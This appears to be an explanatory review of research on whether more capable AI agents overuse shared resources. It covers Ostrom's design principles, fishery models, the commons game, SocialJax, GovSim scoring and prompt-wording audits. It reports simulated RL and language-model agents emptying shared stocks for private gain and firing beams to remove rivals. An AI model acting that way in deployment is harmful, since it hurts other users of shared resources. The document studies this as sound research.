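# Do More Capable Learning Agents Overuse Shared Resources, and Which Institutions Restrain Them?

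## The problem of shared resources and the rules people use to solve it

A common-pool resource is one that is hard to keep people from using, and whatever one user takes is no longer available to others. Fisheries, forests, groundwater basins and irrigation canals are the usual examples. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom (2009) sorts goods by the degree to which they have these two properties. A weather forecast has only the first, because using it leaves no less for others, and food has only the second, because it is easy to lock away. Software agents can also share common-pool resources, such as a simulated fishery, a server or an energy reserve.

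In a simple example, five agents fish a lake that can hold 100 tonnes of fish. The amount of fish in the lake at a given moment is the stock. After the agents fish each month, the remaining stock doubles, up to the 100-tonne limit, but if fewer than 5 tonnes remain, the population dies out. If the lake starts full and each agent catches 10 tonnes a month, 50 tonnes remain and the stock grows back to 100, so the agents can continue forever. If each tries to catch 12, the stock grows back only to 80 after the first month and 40 after the second, and the agents empty the lake in the third. By then they have caught 160 tonnes in total and can catch no more. A group that kept to 10 tonnes each would have caught 150 tonnes by then and would overtake them the next month.

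This is overuse, or taking more than the resource can replace, so that the group ends up with less than it could have had. Overuse depletes the lake because today's catch shrinks the future stock. It congests a server when too many requests at once exceed its capacity, though that capacity is fully restored the next round.

Suppose the lake is under open access, meaning that anyone may take any amount, and one of the five agents catches 11 tonnes instead of 10. The stock then regrows to 98 tonnes instead of 100, and the group has to catch two tonnes less next month to bring the lake back. Split five ways, that reduces each agent's catch by 0.4 tonnes. The agent that took the extra tonne still gains 0.6 tonnes overall, while the other four lose 1.6 between them, so each of the five has a reason to take an extra tonne. An agent alone on the lake would bear the whole loss of two tonnes and would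 do better to leave the fish in the water.

In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, cooperating here means holding back for the group's sake, and defecting means taking the privately better option at the group's cost. Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, illustrates the problem with two herders who share a meadow. If each grazes half the animals that the meadow can feed, each earns 10 units of profit. If both graze as many as they can sell, both earn nothing. If only one holds back, the defector earns 11 and the other loses 1. Each herder therefore earns more by defecting, whether the other cooperates (11 instead of 10) or defects (0 instead of −1). If both follow this reasoning, they earn 0 each when they could have earned 10. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium because neither herder can do better by changing only their own choice.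 The game is called the prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects whom the police question separately.

### Ruin, and the communities that avoided it

In *The Tragedy of the Commons*, the biologist Garrett Hardin (1968) used the example of a pasture open to all to predict that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all." A herdsman who adds an animal keeps the whole gain but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing, so every herdsman keeps adding animals. A decade later, as Ostrom recounts, Hardin saw only two solutions, private enterprise or socialism, and thought that either would require force.

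Hardin also thought that one selfish user was enough to ruin a commons. In a later encyclopedia entry on the economics website Econlib, he wrote that the selfish user first gains an advantage over the restrained ones. Some of the restrained users then see that they are losing out and start to grab their own share before it is gone. In the same entry, he limited the prediction to an "unmanaged commons". This is a large concession because it leaves open how many commons are unmanaged.

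Ostrom argued that many people who share a resource are not trapped like the prisoners in the prisoner's dilemma. The prisoners cannot change their situation, since they sit in separate cells and the prosecutor sets the terms, but people who share a pasture can talk to each other and change the rules. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom examined Spanish irrigation systems, Swiss and Japanese mountain commons and other places where users had kept a shared resource going, in some cases for centuries. The users enforced the rules themselves, with no outside authority present enough to do it from day to day.

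Hardin's model still holds in some settings. In laboratory experiments that Ostrom describes in her Nobel lecture, eight people each divided tokens between an investment with a fixed return and a common pool whose return depended on how much everyone put in. Assuming selfish players, game theory predicted a total of 64 tokens in the common pool, though the group would have earned considerably more with 36. Participants who could not communicate put in even more than 64. When people could talk face to face, overuse fell and joint earnings rose, although nobody could enforce a promise. Hardin and Ostrom largely agree about what happens when users are isolated, and disagree more about how often that is the case.

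### Ostrom's eight design principles

Ostrom at first hoped to find specific rules that successful communities share. She and her colleagues counted 27 different rules on who may use a resource and 112 on how much, where or when users may take from it, but none was reliably associated with success. She then looked for broader features of whole institutions. An institution here is a set of rules, with means of applying them, that changes what users may do or what they lose by doing it. All the long-lived institutions in her 1990 book shared seven features, and the larger and more complex ones had an eighth. Ostrom named these features design principles, but she called the list "still quite speculative" and declined to claim that a community must have them to succeed.

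The list is based on the idea that most users obey such rules on the condition that most others do, because nobody wants to hold back while the neighbours take the fish. That condition is easier to meet when users can see each other keeping the rules.

Twenty years later Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, collected 91 studies evaluating the principles and coded 77 separate cases. For each case they recorded, where the source allowed it, whether each principle was present and whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term. A case supports a principle if the principle was present and the community succeeded, or if the principle was absent and the community failed. For example, 53 cases support the principle of clearly defined users and 10 count against it, a ratio of 5.3.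 The table gives this ratio for every principle and the changes the three reviewers proposed.

| Principle | In one line | Cases in favour per case against | Proposed wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Boundaries | It is clear who may use the resource and where the resource ends | Users 5.3; resource 2.2 | Two principles: user boundaries, resource boundaries |
| 2. Fit | Rules on taking suit local conditions and match what users contribute | Local conditions 5.0; contributions 10.0 | Two principles: fit with local social and environmental conditions; benefits in proportion to contributions |
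| 3. Collective choice | Most people whom the rules affect can take part in changing them | 2.8 | Unchanged |
| 4. Monitoring | Monitors who are users, or answer to them, check the resource and its users | Monitors present 3.8; monitors accountable to users 11.7 | Two principles: monitoring users, monitoring the resource |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | Penalties start small and grow with the offence | 2.3 | Unchanged |
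| 6. Conflict resolution | Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally | 3.2 | Unchanged |
| 7. Right to organise | Outside authorities do not challenge the users' right to make rules | 2.2 | Unchanged |
| 8. Nested enterprises | In larger systems, local bodies work within wider ones | 2.0 | Unchanged |

Every principle has at least twice as many cases for it as against it. The link with success is significant at the usual 5% level for all except the eighth, which is significant only at 10%. Cox and colleagues count a ratio above 10 as very strong support, 5 to 10 as strong, and 2 to 5 as moderate. On that scale, only the accountability of monitors has very strong support. (In their discussion, they also describe the support for both halves of principle 2 as very strong, although the ratios, 5.0 and 10.0, are within the "strong" band.) The monitoring row needs care because the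 reviewers used one distinction to code the principle and another to reword it, so they have no separate ratios for monitoring the resource and monitoring its users.

These figures show that the principles and success tend to occur together, but not that a community in trouble could recover by adopting the principles. The number of usable cases is also modest, ranging from 63 for user boundaries down to 22 for the match between benefits and contributions, and the coders left out cases with ambiguous outcomes.

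The critics mostly argued from theory. Support for the principles averaged 3.73 across the 91 studies, on a scale from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), but only 2.33 across the nine purely theoretical ones. Some of these critics thought the principles too rigid. Herders in the Sahel negotiate access to overlapping zones as the need arises, and sharp boundaries would make this harder. Cox and colleagues accept another objection, that the list is incomplete. Group size and differences among members also matter, and a profitable outside market can undo arrangements that worked while a village was isolated. They recommend treating the principles as features that make success more likely, and they leave open whether the principles hold for systems much larger than a community.

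### Artificial agents in the herders' place

Turner (1993), in *The Tragedy of the Commons and Distributed AI Systems*, argued that the herders' problem will arise whenever agents in a distributed AI system, in which several programs work side by side, share a resource near its capacity. Turner discussed three remedies: conventions, dividing the resource into privately held parts, and "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon", Hardin's phrase. Hogg (1995), in *Social Dilemmas in Computational Ecosystems*, found that programs can fall into social dilemmas even when they share a single overall goal, because each acts on local information that may be late or uncertain.

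Turner wrote before agents could learn much. Today two kinds of agents matter most for shared resources, and they make choices quite differently.

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error and comes to favour actions that earned reward. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, placed such agents on a map with apples. Apples regrow faster where more of them are left nearby, and a patch that the agents have picked bare stays bare until the game restarts. Each agent has a neural network that estimates, from what the agent currently sees, how much reward each possible action will bring in the long run. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and now and then a random one, which lets it discover something better. The learning procedure then compares the estimate with what followed,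 namely

reward just received + discount factor × best estimate for the new situation,

and adjusts the network so that the gap shrinks. Over many thousands of steps the estimates come to reflect delayed consequences as well as immediate ones. The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a reward one step later counts compared with one now. At 0.99, an apple a hundred steps away is worth about 0.37 of an apple today.

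The agent's reward in this procedure is its own harvest, with no term for the stock or the other agents' harvests. The stock affects the agent's reward only because an empty patch lowers its later harvests, and in a group that signal is weak. If one agent spares an apple, another may take it, and the first agent then experiences only a loss. Perolat and colleagues found that an agent alone on a small map did learn to harvest sustainably, so the difficulty comes from sharing the resource rather than from a general inability to learn restraint.

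A language-model agent usually does not learn during the game. A program describes the situation in text, including the rules, the stock, last month's catches and perhaps messages from the other agents. A large language model replies, and the program extracts the number of tonnes to catch from the reply. The model's developers trained it beforehand, first to predict human writing and then to follow instructions and complete tasks. Its training text very likely included Hardin's argument, and a good model can explain the argument on request. But the developers did not train it to conserve a lake's fish. Whether it holds back depends on how the instructions describe its job and on the habits it picked up in training. An instruction to earn as much as possible can lead it to catch the eleventh tonne, just as a reward for fish would.

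### What "more capable" can mean

For agents like these, capability includes at least five things: harvesting skill, network size, amount of training, planning horizon, and reasoning, including reasoning about other agents. There is no good reason to expect all five to change the stock in the same direction.

Harvesting skill is the most obvious danger, because better nets make overfishing possible. If none of the five agents can catch more than 8 tonnes a month, they take at most 40 tonnes in total, the lake refills every month, and they need no rules.

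More training tends to improve this skill first, because the reward for a catch comes at once and the loss from an empty lake comes later. With still more training, the agents may also learn to respond to that loss. The groups that Perolat and colleagues trained went through both stages. At their worst, they collected less than half as many apples as they had at the start, when they moved at random, but they later recovered. A test that stopped halfway through training would have supported the opposite conclusion from one that ran to the end.

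The effect of network size (the number of adjustable values in the neural network) is harder to predict. A larger network can tell more situations apart, such as a shrinking fish stock and a healthy one, but it can also learn more refined ways to reach the fish first.

A long planning horizon gives a lone fisher a reason not to overfish. Taking an extra tonne now reduces that fisher's catch next month by two tonnes, so leaving it in the water is better whenever the discount factor is above 0.5. When five agents share that loss, each loses only 0.4 tonnes, so even a perfectly patient agent gains by taking the fish. Patience begins to help in a group when others react to what an agent does. Under the textbook strategy, "grim trigger", everyone cooperates until somebody defects, and then nobody ever cooperates again. It works in theory, but Ostrom and colleagues found no case of real harvesters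 using it.

Reasoning can lead an agent to restrain itself or to overuse the resource. An agent that works through the arithmetic of the lake can propose 10 tonnes each and explain why. It can also conclude that taking 11 is safe because the other four will keep to 10, or that it should empty the lake first because the others are about to.

This raises the questions of whether greater capability makes a group of agents overuse a shared resource, and whether the rules that restrain people also restrain such agents. The answer to the first may depend on the resource as much as on the agents. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) argues that whether sophistication helps or harms depends entirely on the ratio of the resource's capacity to the number of agents.

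It is unclear which institutions would restrain artificial agents, because the rules people use depend on things that such agents may lack. A villager caught stealing water loses standing among neighbours he will meet for the rest of his life. An agent in a simulation has no standing to lose unless a designer builds it in. But a designer can also write a rule into the software, so that an agent cannot take more than its quota. *Designing for Participation and Change in Digital Institutions* (Frey, Keegan and Krafft, 2019) studies online communities whose rules exist partly as code. It argues that code can check compliance far more literally than a village guard can, but that its rigidity makes it likely to fail in situations its designers did not foresee and lets users turn the rules to other ends.

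## Calculating and measuring overuse

To tell whether more capable agents overuse a resource, we first have to work out how much use it could have sustained. The lake refills completely as long as the agents leave at least 50 tonnes of fish, so it can yield 50 tonnes a month, or 600 over a year. The group that caught 12 tonnes each got only 160 tonnes in total before the fish ran out.

Catching an extra tonne reduces next month's stock only if it leaves fewer than 50 tonnes in the lake. If the agents catch 8 tonnes each, 60 tonnes remain and the lake refills, so the group could have caught 10 tonnes more without reducing next month's stock. Below 50 tonnes, each further tonne caught means two fewer for the group next month. Even with only two users, this favours overuse, because a user who takes an extra tonne gains one tonne now and loses one a month later. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool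 Resources* (Li, Liu and Tu, 2026) gives the general rule that each of N users bears 1/N of the damage, so the incentive for restraint shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

Economists compare actual use with a planner benchmark, the use that a single decision-maker would choose to maximise the whole group's benefit over time. By this measure, a stock can be overused even if it is stable. Suppose earlier fishing has reduced the lake to 60 tonnes. The group can catch 30 tonnes a month from then on and the stock will never fall. A planner would catch only 10 tonnes in the first month, let the lake refill, and catch 50 every month after that. The group would catch 20 tonnes less in the first month and 20 tonnes more in every later month.

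The planner's best catch also depends on when the game ends. If everyone knows that the lake will disappear after the twelfth month, the planner catches 50 tonnes a month for eleven months and all 100 in the last, for a total of 650. A collapse in the final month of a simulation may therefore result from good planning.

### Better nets and fewer fish

The lake model has no fishing costs and no harvesting skill. The standard model that includes both is the Gordon–Schaefer model, named after the economist H. Scott Gordon and the biologist Milner Schaefer, who developed its parts in the 1950s. It has three equations:

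growth of the stock = r · B · (1 − B/K)

catch = q · E · B

profit = (p · q · B − c) · E

Here B is the stock, K is the largest stock the water can hold, r is the growth rate of a small stock, and E is the fishing effort, measured for example in boat-days. The price of a tonne is p, and the cost of a unit of effort is c. Harvesting skill, q, is the share of the stock that one unit of effort catches. *Fisheries bioeconomics* (Seijo, Defeo and Salas, 1998), a manual from the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), gives the profit equation in this form.

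Under open access, new boats arrive as long as fishing pays. They stop when profit reaches zero, which happens when p · q · B = c, or

B = c / (p · q).

The growth rate does not appear in this formula because, however fast the fish breed, boats keep coming until the stock is too thin for the catch to cover the cost of a trip. Doubling skill halves the stock.

The table gives an example with r = 0.4, K = 100 and c/p = 20. The planner's surplus is the value of the catch minus the cost of effort, measured in tonnes of fish.

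| Skill (q) | Open access: stock | Open access: yield | Planner: stock | Planner: yield | Planner: surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80 | 6.4 | 90 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 9.6 | 70 | 8.4 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 20 | 6.4 | 60 | 9.6 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 10 | 3.6 | 55 | 9.9 | 8.1 |

Raising skill from 0.5 to 1 cuts the open-access stock from 40 to 20 and the yield from 9.6 to 6.4. But raising it from 0.25 to 0.5 increases the yield, because less skilled boats leave fish uncaught that the stock could easily replace. The yield peaks at 10, when the stock is at half of capacity, and more skill beyond that point lowers it. So an experiment could find that skill raises or lowers the yield, depending on the starting skill level.

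The surplus under open access is zero in every row, while the surplus under a planner rises with each improvement in skill, so better nets increase the loss from having no rules. Effort is a poor guide to this loss. The open-access fleet works a third less at a skill of 1 than at 0.5 (0.32 units of effort instead of 0.48), so someone counting boat-days would conclude that it had become more restrained.

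The formula assumes that anyone can join, but most simulations have a fixed number of agents. If five fishers, all with a skill of 1, each choose the constant effort that earns them the most given the others' efforts, the same equations give a stock of 33, which is above the open-access level of 20 but well below the planner's 60.

A planner does not always conserve the stock. Li and colleagues point out that a sole owner may find it best to sell all the fish if money in the bank grows faster than the fish population.

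### Why patient users may still leave fish in the water

Patience alone does not stop five self-interested agents from overfishing the lake, because a tonne of fish left in the water at most doubles. Many real stocks grow proportionally faster when they are small, which changes the result.

The economists David Levhari and Leonard Mirman analysed such a case in 1980, in a model known as the fish war. Two countries fish the same sea. If y is the stock left after fishing, measured so that the unfished level is 1, the next period's stock is y to the power α, where α is between 0 and 1. Each country values its catch logarithmically, so going from one tonne to two is worth as much as going from ten to twenty, and catching nothing has a value of minus infinity. Each country picks the catch that is best for itself over all future periods, given how the other will fish at every possible stock level.

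If one country owned the sea, it would leave a share αδ of the fish in the water, where δ is the discount factor. Two competing countries leave only αδ / (2 − αδ). With α = 0.5 and δ = 0.95, the sole owner leaves 47.5%, two competing countries leave 31%, and five would leave 15%. With this α, the stock also settles at these fractions of its unfished level.

This is clear overuse, but the fish survive. As the stock shrinks, each fish left in the water produces more offspring, until even a fifth of the benefit is enough to make a selfish country hold back. The two rivals also leave more fish when they are more patient: 14% when δ is 0.5 and 31% when it is 0.95. But even as δ approaches 1, they leave only 33%, while a sole owner leaves 50%.

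The countries in this model make no threats. If users do punish overuse, for example with the grim trigger, much less patience may be enough. Li and colleagues give the condition for a repeated prisoner's dilemma:

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P),

where T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R the payoff when both cooperate and P the payoff when both defect. For Ostrom's two herders these are 11, 10 and 0, so a discount factor of 1/11 would do. This is almost no patience at all, but the strategy is brittle. If one herder mistakes the effects of a dry summer for cheating, cooperation ends forever.

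Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, computed both kinds of benchmark for a simulated energy reserve that four households share, as a standard for judging language-model agents. Their planner picks one policy for all four households to maximise the total value of their electricity service. Their open-access calculation lets each household maximise its own service, and searches for a point where none of them gains by changing its policy alone. (Here "open access" means that no rule limits use. The number of users stays at four, unlike in Gordon's model.)

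The reserve gap, which measures overuse, is the average percentage by which the reserve falls short of the level at which it refills fastest. In the harshest condition, where demand was 20% higher than the reserve's fastest rate of refilling, the planner and the four selfish households both kept the gap at zero with a discount factor of 0.95. With a discount factor of 0.90, the selfish households had a gap of 58%. In conditions without scarcity, they preserved the reserve at either discount factor.

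Patient, self-interested users would have kept a reserve like this one, so self-interest alone does not explain why agents empty it when they do. However, the calculation only lets households choose fixed fractions (how much to contribute, cut back and request) and stick to them, and the search finds an approximate equilibrium. Policies that react to the level of the reserve might change the numbers.

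### The commons game and its four measures

Formulas like these work only for simple resources. When agents move around a map and learn as they go, researchers can't easily calculate what selfish agents will do, so they run simulations.

In the commons game of Perolat and colleagues, each spot where an apple can grow has a chance of regrowing one at every step. The chance depends on the number of apples within a distance of two squares:

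| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | forever |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 10 steps |

Thinning out a patch therefore slows its regrowth tenfold, and taking the last apple stops regrowth entirely. An agent sees only the part of the map in front of it. It can move, turn, stand still or fire a beam that removes any agent it hits from the game for 25 steps. A game lasts 1,000 steps.

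Perolat and colleagues describe each game with four measures and average each measure over many games. In the formulas, N is the number of agents, T the number of steps, and Rᵢ the total reward of agent i, which is the number of apples it collected.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | (R₁ + … + R_N) / T | Apples the group collects per step |
| Equality | 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ abs(Rᵢ − Rⱼ) / (2N · Σᵢ Rᵢ) | 1 if all collect the same, 1/N if one agent collects everything |
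| Sustainability | (t₁ + … + t_N) / N, where tᵢ is the average step at which agent i collects an apple | About 500 if the harvest is steady, lower if the apples run out early |
| Peace | (N · T − total steps agents spend removed from the game) / T | Average number of agents in play |

The study uses four measures (efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace) because any one of them can mislead. Equality is perfect when agents strip the map of apples in equal shares. A group that picks one apple every hundred steps scores well on sustainability but forgoes nearly all the apples it could have harvested. Peace can fall while efficiency and sustainability rise, because an agent that is out of the game picks no apples.

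An individual agent's reward is what the agent learns to increase, but measuring it over a short period can hide overuse. Suppose one of the five fishers on the lake catches 20 tonnes a month while the others keep to 10. The fish stock falls to 80 tonnes, then 40, then zero. If the fishers divide the last 40 tonnes in proportion to what each tried to catch, the first fisher has caught 53 tonnes after three months, compared with 30 under restraint. A developer who tracked only this agent for three months would report a 78% improvement. Over twelve months, however, its total remains 53 tonnes, compared with the 120 it would have caught under restraint.

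### Reading a Schelling diagram

The four measures describe what a group did but not an individual agent's incentive to behave differently. Perolat and colleagues show this incentive with a diagram that the economist Thomas Schelling introduced in 1973. The horizontal axis shows how many of the other agents cooperate. One line shows the average return of an agent that cooperates, and another shows the average return of an agent that defects. A third line often shows the average for the whole group.

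For Ostrom's two herders, the cooperator's line runs from −1 (the other defects) to 10 (the other cooperates), and the defector's line runs from 0 to 11. The defector's line is higher everywhere, so each herder defects and gets 0 (the left end of the defector's line). This is a dilemma because each would get 10 (the right end of the cooperator's line) if both cooperated.

In other diagrams the lines cross, and a designer can tell from where they cross what kind of problem to solve. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes fear, where defecting brings a higher reward when few others cooperate, from greed, where it does so when many cooperate. The herders have both motives. If there is only fear, an agent surrounded by cooperators does best by cooperating, so a group that is already cooperating has no reason to stop. Assurance that the others will hold back might then be enough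 to restrain each agent. It is not enough when there is greed, because defecting becomes more rewarding as the others hold back more.

The lines compare only two strategies, which the researcher has to choose. Guo and colleagues take their cooperators from groups trained on a shared reward and their defectors from groups trained on individual rewards. An agent with a third strategy, such as harvesting lightly until the last hundred steps, might do better than either.

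SocialJax is a set of nine simulated environments for such dilemmas. Three of them are versions of the apple game: one on an open map, one with two rooms that each have one entrance, and one whose rooms each have two entrances, so that guarding a room takes two agents. The software runs thousands of copies of a game in parallel on a graphics processor. A billion steps of one of its simpler games take under 3 hours, while an older test suite takes about 150 or 1,300 hours, depending on the training software. To study capability, researchers can therefore train agents of many sizes many times and follow them well past the point at which the group first fails.

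Apples grow back much more slowly in SocialJax than in the 2017 game. In SocialJax, the chance that an apple regrows at each step is 0.025 with three or more apples nearby, 0.005 with two and 0.001 with one. With one apple nearby, regrowth takes 1,000 steps on average, compared with 100 in the 2017 game. Agents that do worse in SocialJax may do so because the apples regrow more slowly, so results from the two games are not comparable.

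Guo and colleagues also count the apples left on the map, as a sign of restraint. Selfish agents on the open map left about one apple and earned 67. Agents trained on a shared reward left 24 and earned about 420. Agents trained by another method to favour the others' rewards over their own left the most, 38, but earned only 255. The researchers note that such agents may leave apples for others, and that some may pick none. Because a large number of remaining apples can mean either good management or an unused resource, the count has to be read together with the harvest.

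### GovSim, and a score that stopped working

The lake with five fishers comes from GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), which *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced for language-model agents. Each month, the agents privately decide how much to catch. The program carries out all the decisions at once and reveals them, and the agents then talk freely before the fish regrow. A run lasts at most twelve months. Two other versions use the same arithmetic but replace the fish with grass that sheep eat or clean water that factories pollute.

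The central quantity is the sustainability threshold, the largest total catch that leaves next month's stock no smaller than this month's. For a stock of up to 100 tonnes, it is half the stock. Piatti and colleagues then report:

- survival time, the number of months before the collapse, and survival rate, the share of runs that last all twelve;
- total gain, the catch of each agent over the run;
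- efficiency, the group's total catch as a share of 600 tonnes, with a maximum of 100%;
- equality, with the same formula as in the commons game;
- over-usage, the percentage of individual catches that exceed the sustainability threshold.

Efficiency cannot reach zero for a group that takes all the fish. Emptying the lake in the first month yields 100 tonnes, or 16.7%.

A larger problem is that over-usage compares one agent's catch with the threshold for the whole group. On a full lake, an agent counts as overusing only if it alone catches more than 50 tonnes. If five agents catch 12 tonnes each and destroy the lake in three months, over-usage is still zero.

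Even in 2024, models that managed the resource very differently could get similar over-usage scores. The small model Llama-3-8B emptied every resource in the first month and had an over-usage of 20%, while Claude 3 Opus kept the resource going for the full year in almost half of its runs and had 21%. The score did reflect a real behaviour, since weak models often tried to take most of the lake's fish at once, which newer models rarely do. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight recent models on a variant of the lake in which agents can write laws, and found that over-usage never exceeded 1.08% of catches. Many of these groups still ruined the lake. Without laws, groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents lasted 2.6 months on average.

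Researchers have proposed two replacements. Rehm measures the share of months in which the group's total catch exceeds half the lake's capacity. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, compares each agent's catch with an equal share of the threshold to see who was responsible for overuse, because the agents in that study have unequal power. The table applies all three scores to four imaginary groups on the lake.

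| | 10 each | 12 each | One takes 14, four take 9 | 5 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival time (months) | 12 | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| Efficiency | 100% | 27% | 100% | 50% |
| Equality | 1 | 1 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Over-usage (Piatti and colleagues) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Months over half of capacity (Rehm) | 0% | 67% | 0% | 0% |
| Catches over an equal share (Borah) | 0% | 100% | 20% | 0% |

Rehm's score is the better sign of danger to the lake, but it is based on the lake's capacity rather than its current stock. In the third month of the collapse, the group takes the last 40 tonnes, and the score does not count that month as overuse because 40 is less than 50. Borah's score uses the current stock, but it also flags the agent that takes 14 tonnes while the others catch less to compensate, which is a question of fairness and does not harm the fish. None of the three scores distinguishes the ideal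 group from the group that catches half of what it could, so efficiency is needed as well.

The original over-usage score is still in use. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) combines GovSim's measures into one overall grade and gives over-usage a quarter of the weight. If recent models almost never register over-usage, they all get nearly full marks for that quarter, and the differences between them look smaller than they are.

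### What to hold fixed

To isolate the effect of capability, a researcher has to compare agents of different capability under the same conditions. The resource must have the same growth rule, capacity and starting stock. The number of agents, the limits on what each can take, the information they have and their chances to talk must also be the same. So must the reward or instructions, because an agent told to maximise its profit and one told to live well with its neighbours have different goals, regardless of their capability.

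A fair comparison of agents that learn by trial and error covers the whole course of training, because a large network and a small one may overuse the resource most at different times.

The effect of capability is harder to isolate in language models, because a newer model usually differs from an older one in size, training text and how its developers taught it to behave. If the newer model keeps the lake's fish stock from collapsing, it may reason better, or its developers may have trained it to be more agreeable. A cleaner test varies how much the same model can reason before it answers. Rehm and, separately, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did this in part of their experiments. Harvesting skill hardly varies in these tests, because any agent in GovSim can ask for all the fish in the lake by typing a number.

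Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also filled each group with copies of one model, so that differences between groups could not come from mixing models. They hid the length of the run from the agents, so that no agent would know which round was last and have a reason to take everything in it. They counted each run of four agents and 24 rounds as one observation, because agents that draw on the same reserve are not independent.

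The number of runs matters for the same reason. GovSim's standard is five runs per scenario. A group with a one-in-three chance of collapsing in each run would survive all five about 13% of the time, and would then appear never to collapse.

### Checking whether the wording decides the result

More runs do not help if the result depends on how the researcher phrased the instructions. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had language models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. They told each agent that it was strategic and wanted to maximise its payoff, and varied only the layout of this description. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, their cooperation rate was 76 percentage points lower with a bulleted list than with plain prose. The same change in layout changed the rate by about 77 points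 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

In October, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) published slightly revised figures in a follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*. GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time with the prose description and 23.0% with the list. They also measured how much of the effect comes from the interaction between agents. Changing the layout shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against opponents that followed fixed rules and by 75 points against another copy of itself. The effect was also larger against a copy for Claude and Gemini, but smaller for DeepSeek. Testing the wording on a single agent therefore doesn't reliably show how a group will react.

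The prisoner's dilemma has two options and no stock to deplete, so these numbers do not apply directly to a lake. An agent that can see the fish disappearing might correct itself, which a player of the simpler game cannot do. It might also do worse, since an early overcatch leaves the whole group with less room for error. Either way, a shift of 75 points is large enough to obscure many differences between models.

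In their May paper, Ye and colleagues ask that no claim be stronger than the checks behind it. They divide the changes a researcher might test into two groups. Design changes alter the simulated world itself, including the model, the agents' memory, the rules of interaction or the population size. Representation changes alter only how the program describes that world, through format, word choice or the order of instructions. Using an accompanying "audit card", researchers write down their claim and choose the changes in advance, then report which results survived and narrow the claim accordingly.

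They respond to the objection that these checks are too expensive by matching the number of checks to the study's purpose. A study that only explores a possibility needs a few, one that explains why something happens needs more, and one that recommends a policy needs the most. They also advise testing several families of models before making claims about "LLM agents" in general.

Their main concern is with simulations that stand in for human societies. When researchers study the agents for their own sake, the agents do not need to resemble people. A company that will run a known model with known instructions can test exactly that combination. But a claim that more capable models overuse shared resources covers many models and many possible instructions. If a group sustains the lake's stock when its instructions are in prose but depletes it when they are in a list, the experiment has measured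 the effect of formatting.

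## Testing agents trained by reinforcement learning at different levels of capability

Research on how more capable agents affect a shared resource goes back to two 2017 studies by researchers at the AI laboratory DeepMind. Perolat and colleagues followed agents through training in the commons game, where the apples can run out permanently. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, varied the size of the agents' neural networks, the discount factor and the amount of past experience the agents learned from.

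### Larger networks learn the harder skill

Leibo and colleagues used two games for two players. In Gathering, players earn a reward of 1 for each apple they pick, and each can fire a beam at the other. A player hit twice leaves the game for a while. Shooting earns no reward, but the shooter then has all the apples until the other player returns. They therefore counted frequent shooting as defection and peaceful picking as cooperation.

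In Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey. When one catches it, each wolf nearby gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. A wolf cooperates by hunting with the other and defects by hunting alone.

| Change to the agents | Shooting in Gathering | Lone hunting in Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Larger network | More | Less |
| Higher discount factor | More | More |
| Larger store of past experience | Less | Less |

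Of the three, only network size had opposite effects in the two games. Leibo and colleagues explain this by how hard each behaviour is to learn. In Gathering, a player can pick apples while almost ignoring the other, but hitting a moving opponent takes aim. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is simpler than hunting together, which requires the wolves to find each other first or one to wait near the prey until the other arrives. A larger network has more capacity to learn the harder behaviour, which is harmful in Gathering and helpful in Wolfpack.

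Payoffs alone would not have predicted this result. Leibo and colleagues paired cooperative and aggressive agents, recorded what each earned, and found prisoner's dilemmas in both games. But these payoffs are what agents earn after they have mastered a strategy, so they don't reflect how hard the strategy was to learn.

The explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the result and did not test it separately. One test would be to widen the beam until aiming is easy. If the explanation is right, agents with small networks should then shoot about as often as agents with large ones.

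Gathering is also a poor model of a fishery, because its players cannot overuse the apples. Each apple grows back a fixed number of steps after a player picks it, however few apples are left. Picking quickly therefore never reduces the later supply, and leaving an apple unpicked only delays the next one. The finding that larger networks make agents more aggressive is about conflict over a scarce supply, and we can't infer from it what those agents would do to a stock that can collapse. More shooting might even protect such a stock, since players can't pick anything while they are out of the game.

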